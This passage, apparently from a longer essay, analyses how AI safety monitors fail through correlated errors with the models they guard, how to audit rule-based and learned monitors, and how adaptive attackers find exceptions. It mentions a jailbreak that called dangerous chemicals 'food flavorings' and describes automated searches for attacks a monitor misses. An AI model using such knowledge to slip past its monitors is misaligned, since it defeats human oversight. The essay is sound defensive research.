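Shared training data and ancestor models matter most when the monitor is a language model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

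A monitor that works out its own answer and compares it with the guarded system's will still flag a disagreement if the two make different mistakes, but it will approve a wrong answer if both make the same mistake.

Models from the same company agreed more on wrong answers, by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Company names don't always show which models are connected. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them.

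Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied how this affects a model that judges another. Their measure of similarity corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone produces:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If two models are each right on 90% of questions, they would by chance both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. If the actual figure is 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes the models' confidence into account.

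Nine models judged the written answers of 39 models to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. The judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this correlation, since better models tend both to resemble a good judge and to deserve higher scores. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

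The study also compared 130 models and found that models from different developers made more similar mistakes as they became more capable. If this continues, monitors for the most capable systems will be the most likely to make the same mistakes as the systems they guard, at least when developers build the monitors from models of similar ability. All 130 models are now old, and the study shows a correlation without establishing its cause.

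A model can also favor its own work for reasons unrelated to what it knows. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models rated identical actions as safer and more correct when they believed they had taken the actions themselves. The effect was strongest for actions they had just generated. A coding agent that reviews its own change in the same session is in this position, and a separate monitor that sees the action without that history should be less affected.

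Most of these tests measure knowledge and reasoning rather than safety, so they may overstate the problem for monitors. A monitor doesn't have to repeat the guarded system's task. A model may be talked into writing instructions for a weapon and still recognize them as dangerous when asked to classify them.

### The gain from a different model family

The obvious remedy is to build the monitor from another company's model, and several studies have measured how much this helps. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one follows from the other. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared 15 models on exam questions. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 openly available models judge whether claims were true, reading the verdicts from two kinds of linear probe as well as from the models'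 text. These are the average correlations between two models' errors:

| Study | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, several subjects | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, one harder test | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, simpler probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, logistic probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Switching model families always lowers the correlation, but it stays well above zero. In Kohli's study, each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most similar (0.60).

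Gorbett and colleagues also measured how often both models accepted the same false claim. This rate was lower across families than within them with the simpler probe (8.9% versus 9.8%), but higher with the logistic probe (8.9% versus 8.4%). The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so testing a particular pair would tell a developer much more than knowing which companies made the models.

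The effect may be somewhat larger for a good monitor, because correlation accounts for more of the joint failures when failures are rarer. The probes were wrong on roughly a fifth of false claims, and at that rate two models often fail together by chance. If both systems failed on 5% of cases, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut joint failures from 1.96% to 1.49%. Halving the monitor's miss rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would cut them further, to 1.35%, so it's not worth choosing a clearly worse monitor just because it comes from another company.

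Adding more models has limited value too. Kohli converts the average correlation φ among k judges into an equivalent number of independent votes, k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ). Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time; if they had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. Changing the prompt's wording or the randomness of the answers made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

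Panels of people scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same scale, so people seem more independent than models here. The comparison favors people somewhat, because the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli also drew the human votes at random from the pooled answers instead of following individuals across questions.

Pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the monitors fail together. Suppose each of three monitors misses half of some difficult attacks, and each pair jointly misses a quarter. All three may miss the same quarter, or there may be no attack that all three miss. Chen found that 67 models all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, about two and a half times the rate predicted from pairwise correlations. But 17 is a small number, and some of those problems may have errors in the answer key. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) raises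 the same possibility for confident errors shared by GPT-4.1 and Claude models, in a sample of only 46 questions.

Chen also found that among equally good models, a group with less similar errors did better than a group with more similar errors. Diversity of errors therefore helps, but brand names are a poor measure of it.

### Unlike monitors and different inputs

Combining two different kinds of monitor has worked better. Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe combined with a separate classifier on about 7,000 recorded attempts to get past Claude's safeguards. The mistakes of these two monitors overlap less than those of two classifiers, and together they let through fewer attacks than either alone and fewer than two classifiers together. The researchers chose each combination's weights on the same data they used to measure the gain, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights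 did nearly as well.

This result is surprising because the probe was hardly independent of the guarded model. It read Claude Sonnet 4's internal activations and was trained on labels from a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. Two monitors can evidently complement each other even when both derive from the same model.

Gorbett and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Replacing text answers with the simpler probe cut the rate at which two models accepted the same false claim from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate. The correlation between the two models was slightly higher for the probes (0.28) than for the text answers (0.25). However, they compared pairs of probes with pairs of text answers, while Cunningham and colleagues paired a probe with a classifier. Both results can be true if the benefit comes from mixing methods and not from the probes themselves.

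The effect of giving the monitor different information is harder to evaluate. Attackers got past Anthropic's older output classifier by having the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", which looks harmless unless the monitor also sees the question. The exchange classifier sees both the question and the answer and had fewer serious failures per query, but it is also larger than the output classifier it replaced, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the extra information from the effect of size.

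Giving the monitor different inputs is the only direct remedy for a faulty sensor or a missing detail. A second model from another company won't help if it reads the same false record. For the traffic light, different inputs would mean a second way to detect an emergency vehicle. For the refund agent, they would mean looking up the amount in the payment system instead of taking it from the conversation. The studies of correlated model errors give every model the same questions, so they don't test either change.

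### Separately written tests

Knight and Leveson describe a flaw in a testing method that applies directly to automatically built monitors. Some engineers had argued that having two versions of a program makes testing easy, because nobody has to work out the right answers. Testers run both versions on many inputs and assume the output is correct whenever the versions agree. Researchers in two earlier experiments did this without checking the answers independently, so they could have missed any mistake that both versions shared.

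Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial way to find shared errors without knowing the right answers. They give two models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, whichever claim is true. Suppose that both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The test detects only those 6, because the shared mistake in the other 4 produces no contradiction. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted in their text answers were false, and the test could prove only 2% to 11%.

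Finding a shared mistake requires a source of correct answers that doesn't contain the same mistake. Knight and Leveson describe one project in which researchers prepared two independent specifications and compared them mathematically, which exposed faults before anyone wrote the programs. In another project, one person wrote specifications in three different languages, so the same misunderstanding could easily have ended up in all three.

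In *Natural Synthesis*, almost a quarter of the circuits that passed a check against Gemini's own translation failed against the original specification. The first check couldn't reveal these errors. This is the clearest measurement of what a separate test adds, though the share may be lower for simpler rules.

Separate tests can measure shared failures only if the failures are common enough to show up. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent when a system has to be extremely reliable. If a monitor and a guarded system each fail once in 10,000 cases, and their failures are independent, they will fail together about once in 100 million cases. To show with 95% confidence that joint failures are no more common than that, testers would need to run about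 300 million representative cases without a joint failure.

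## How automatically built monitors are audited

No realistic number of tests can show that a monitor and the system it guards almost never fail together, but many of the monitor's own faults are much easier to find. If the monitor consists of rules written in formal logic, software can find some of these faults before the monitor handles any requests. A learned monitor has no rules to inspect, so auditors have to estimate its error rates from samples.

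### Checking a refund rule

Take the rule that refunds above $50 need approval. In code, the monitor blocks a refund if

amount > 50 and not approved.

The simplest check is whether a rule's condition can ever be true. If a faulty translation requires the refund amount to be both above and below 50, no refund meets the condition and the rule never blocks anything. A solver can establish this for all possible requests at once. *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a free tool from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for Cedar, the language of the generated hospital rules. The tool finds permissions that can never apply, permissions that a ban always overrides, and rule sets that deny every request of some type. AWS also runs such checks on rules that a language model drafts from plain English.

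A rule can also be satisfiable and still never fire. If the payment system marks every refund as approved by default, a rule against unapproved refunds never blocks anything, and every log shows compliance. Verification researchers call such a pass vacuous. In 2001, Beer and colleagues published an efficient way to detect vacuous passes. In their experience, about 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first checks of a new hardware design, and each of these passes pointed to a real problem. *Bounded Loops* (2026) notes that nothing equivalent exists for the test suites that usually check software agents. A crude substitute is to count how often each rule has blocked something and investigate those that never have.

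The auditor next checks for conflicts between rules. Suppose another rule permits immediate refunds for cancelled flights, so that a $300 refund for a cancelled flight falls under both rules. In Cedar the ban overrides the permission, so the rules don't contradict each other. AWS's tool reports an overridden permission only if the ban cancels it completely, and it wouldn't report this one, which still applies to refunds up to $50. To find the conflict, an auditor would have to use the solver to search directly for a request that one rule permits and the other forbids. Someone at the airline would then have to decide which rule should take priority.

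Comparing a rule with a separately written version can reveal mistakes that a consistency check would miss. An example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* limits refunds to "$500 or less", but its code requires the amount to be below 500, so the monitor would deny a refund of exactly $500. A solver that compared this code with a correct version would report that the AWS code is less permissive.

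Separately built versions often disagree. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, had two models independently turn the entry criteria of 96 clinical trials into numerical conditions. When GPT-4.1-mini played both roles, the versions agreed for 59.3% of the trials that could be compared, ranging from 79% for trials with one to three conditions to 15% for those with eight or more. The newest pair of models agreed on only 34.4%. One model had to read the criteria literally and the other had to infer their intent, which probably caused some of the disagreement. The study had no answer key, so a disagreement doesn't show which version is wrong.

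Agreement between the two models' programs can be misleading. In one case, both versions included the same condition, which no patient could meet. A satisfiability check would catch this error. In another, the second model's program passed only because it called the first model's program instead of applying its own conditions. In an early design that gave both models the same list of extracted facts, 50 of 52 trials passed at the first attempt, because the shared list removed almost every way the programs could differ.

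### Faults planted on purpose

Mutation testing measures how good a rule's tests are by inserting small faults into the rule and counting how many the tests catch. Suppose the refund rule has three tests, which check that the monitor allows $20 without approval, blocks $80 without approval, and allows $80 with approval. A better set adds two tests at the boundary, which check that the monitor allows $50.00 and blocks $50.01 without approval.

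| Planted fault | Three tests | Five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 500 instead of 50 | Caught | Caught |
| "Or" instead of "and" | Caught | Caught |
| Approval ignored | Caught | Caught |
| "At least 50" instead of "above 50" | Missed | Caught |
| Limit of 60 instead of 50 | Missed | Caught |

The five tests catch every planted fault, but they don't check how the monitor handles two $30 refunds on the same order, because the rule and the faults only involve single refunds. A planted fault can also be harmless. If all refunds are in whole dollars, changing "above 50" to "at least 51" has no effect, so no test can detect it.

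In *Text2NGAC*, Habib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted faults to test a program that checks access rules that language models have translated from English. In the first run, on two of the four collections of rules, the program missed all 60 permissions that the researchers had added without any basis in the text. They fixed this by requiring every permission to be linked to its source sentence, and the program then caught 915 of 918 planted faults.

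That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had designed these faults around the program's own checks. When they imitated real translation mistakes, the program caught most kinds, but it caught only 11 of 120 cases in which permission for a single field of a patient's record became permission for the whole record. Of all the plausible-looking faults that could widen access, it caught 38%. An additional check against the source sentence caught 114 of the 120, but also flagged 2% to 5% of correct permissions for review.

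Planted faults can also expose a specification that is too loose. "The monitor never blocks a refund of $50 or less" is true of the correct refund monitor, but also of one that allows everything. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes a way to find such loose specifications. The method makes small changes to a correct program, looks for inputs that now give a wrong output, and checks whether the model-written specification rejects that output. This check would be a sensible addition to VeriGuard, where the same model writes the code and the constraints.

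Language models increasingly write the tests too. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) scores these tests by how many planted faults they catch and discards any that fail on the correct code. Fixed rules generate the faults, so the faults don't depend on the model being tested. But this method needs code known to be correct. With a newly generated monitor, a failing test may be the only sign that the monitor is wrong, and discarding that test would hide the problem.

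### Test scores for learned monitors

Moving a learned monitor's threshold trades misses for false alarms, so auditors should compare monitors' miss rates at the same false-positive rate. They can set each threshold to flag, for example, 0.1% of harmless cases, then count misses on harmful cases that the developers didn't use in training. Anthropic didn't publish a miss rate like this for its retrained biology classifier. The harmless set has to be large because, with only 1,000 cases, the threshold would depend on about one false alarm. With 100,000 cases there would be about 100, enough to estimate the false-positive rate to within roughly 20%.

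A monitor that scores well on one dataset may score poorly on another. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guardrail models and reports a 57.2% drop in performance on new prompts that weren't from public benchmarks. It suggests that benchmark prompts had leaked into training data, although the new prompts may also have been harder. *LongGuard* (2026) tested 15 guardrails on long texts, and only two performed well. Of the rest, some nearly stopped working, some missed harmful content in the middle of the text, and others gave answers that software couldn't read. An audit that used only short prompts would have missed these failures.

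The labels in benchmarks are often wrong too. *HaloGuard 1.0* reviewed 1,420 of its own classifier's apparent errors and judged that 77% of the apparent misses were harmless prompts mislabelled as harmful, while 3% of the apparent false alarms were due to wrong labels. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports the opposite mistake, such as questions about lethal methods that a benchmark had labelled safe.

Both teams were judging their own classifiers, and reviewing only the apparent errors can never lower a score. If a label is wrong and the classifier makes the same mistake, the case counts as correct and nobody reviews it. A fair review would also relabel a random sample of the apparent successes. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) goes further and relabels 32,460 examples from nine datasets, using several language models and human reviewers. This should remove many labeling errors, but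 models often make the same mistakes, so a label they agree on can still be wrong.

### Counting misses in live traffic

Auditing a monitor on live traffic avoids the question of whether the test cases are realistic, but people usually review only what the monitor flags. They can count false alarms this way, but not misses, because nobody has labelled the rest of the traffic.

Auditors can estimate how many cases a monitor misses by labeling a random sample of the unflagged ones. This works well if misses are fairly common. If 10 of 1,000 sampled refunds broke the rule, the true share is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%. When harms are rare, a random sample reveals little. In the earlier example of a chatbot with 10 million exchanges, the monitor caught 95 harmful ones and missed 5. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged exchanges would contain none of those 5 about 99.5% of the time. The auditor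 could then conclude only that there are probably fewer than 3,000 misses, which is too imprecise to tell whether the monitor catches 95% of harmful exchanges or 3%.

Auditors can better estimate how many harmful exchanges a monitor missed by sampling suspicious cases more heavily and weighting the results to correct for it. Suppose the monitor let through a million exchanges, of which 10,000 scored just below the threshold. Reviewers read 1,000 of these and 1,000 of the other 990,000. They find 20 harmful exchanges in the first group and none in the second. Each exchange they read represents 10 in the first group and 990 in the second, so the estimate is 20 × 10 = 200 misses.

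In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) divide the cases into groups and sample the more suspicious ones in each group more often. In one test, 100 labels chosen this way gave an estimate about as precise as a simple random sample of 900. On other data the gain was small, and sometimes a simpler weighting did better.

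The method depends on the scores being informative. In the example, finding no misses among 1,000 low-scoring exchanges means there could still be almost 3,000 in that group, far more than the estimate of 200. An attack that the monitor confidently scores as harmless would be in that group. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) applies weighted sampling to a model that searches police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, and it notes a similar limit. Reviewers found no false positives among 27 true negatives, but the paper treats this as only a loose bound. With a simple random sample of that size, the true false-positive rate could still be about 10%.

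### Thirty thousand clean tests

If a monitor misses a share p of harmful cases, it passes all of n independent tests on such cases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If a monitor passes all n tests, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the miss rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests with no misses, or about 47,000 with one miss.

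Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examines how much evidence a clean result, meaning one with no harmful responses, provides. With 520 prompts, the size of the benchmark AdvBench, a clean result is about 14 times as likely if the harm rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, so it is good evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough to test for common harms but far too small to test for rare, catastrophic ones.

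The formula also assumes that someone notices every failure. Medical researchers use it for side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly a study looked for them. In tests of AI monitors, a language model often does the looking by grading the outputs. If it recognizes only half of the harmful outputs, 30,000 clean tests show a miss rate below 1 in 5,000, not 1 in 10,000. A grader similar to the monitor may also overlook the same outputs that the monitor missed.

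Graders also raise false alarms. A grader that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges would report about 10,000 false misses in the chatbot's traffic and at most 5 real ones. Models are therefore useful for finding possible misses, but people still have to confirm them and check a random sample of the exchanges the grader passed.

The tests must also be independent. If a model generates 30,000 prompts by rewording 30 attacks, the prompts may provide little more evidence than the original 30.

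### Attackers who search for the exceptions

Even 30,000 independent tests are weak evidence of how a monitor will perform against an attacker who adapts, because they measure its miss rate on randomly chosen attacks. A monitor that misses 1 in 20,000 attacks of the kind the testers use has a 22% chance of passing all 30,000 tests. An attacker who automatically tries 60,000 variants has a 95% chance of finding one that works, and can then reuse and share it. From then on, the monitor may miss nearly all of that attacker's requests.

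Red-teaming imitates such a search, but its results are harder to turn into a rate. Kaur argues that a failed attempt to break a monitor is informative only if the same attempt would have succeeded against a worse one. If a red-teaming campaign would break 90% of weak monitors and 10% of strong ones, its failure makes the odds that the monitor is strong nine times higher. If it would break 90% of both, its failure leaves those odds unchanged.

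These percentages are usually unknown. Auditors could estimate the first by giving the same red team a deliberately weakened monitor, a kind of mutation testing for the red team. Kaur thinks the most important open question about these limits is how much an adaptive search can establish about rare harms.

### Who audits, and what they need to see

Most published error rates come from the people who built the monitor. Company teams have access to the traffic and the internal versions, but they also have an interest in good results. Some governments have their own testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. In 2025 it published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse, asking developers to state what a safeguard must achieve, collect evidence that it does, and plan how to reassess it after release.

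Outside audits are about to become more common in the United States. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord in September, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Each company agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor assess whether they work, and have a board committee review the results. The companies agreed to hire the auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for the controls by January 31, 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The auditors may therefore start before there are standards to audit against. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that no date is set for them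 to finish.

It is also unclear which monitors the audits will cover. The White House statement mentions controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This wording describes monitors for software agents better than it describes a biology classifier.

The auditors' access will matter at least as much as their independence. To audit the hospital rules, they would need the English policy, the Cedar rules and the program that sets the flags, since the problem with confirmations was in that program. To measure a classifier's misses at a chosen false-positive rate, they need its scores as well as its verdicts. They also need to sample unflagged traffic, which contains private conversations, and to see records of which traffic reached the monitor, so they can catch gaps like the one for Anthropic's contractors. Published scores should come with their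 scope, since the 100% that Sistla and colleagues report for Tether covers only in-scope attacks.

### After the monitor changes

An audit applies to one version of a monitor, and automatic construction makes new versions easy to produce. If the rules are written in logic, much of the re-audit can also be automated. The Cedar tool can compare the old and new rules over all possible requests and report whether the new rules are equivalent, more permissive, less permissive, or a mixture. In AWS's example, a programmer splits one rule for a photo-sharing site into three simpler ones. The new rules look equivalent to the original, but the tool finds that owners can no longer view some of their own private photos.

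A monitor can also behave differently after a vendor updates the underlying model, even if the monitor's owner changes nothing. Habib and colleagues found that the first step of their translation was about 22 percentage points less accurate on one collection of rules when they reran it with the vendor's current model. An audit record should therefore include the exact model version along with the prompt, the threshold and the rules.

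No solver can compare two large classifiers on every possible prompt, so a retrained monitor needs new tests. The old labelled cases are still useful, especially for finding harmful cases that the previous version caught and the new one misses. On live traffic, reviewers can save work by labelling only the exchanges on which the two versions disagree. These labels show which version misses more, but not how many harmful exchanges both miss. Old test cases become less useful each time developers use the results to improve the monitor, because the next version may do well on them without being better at catching new attacks.
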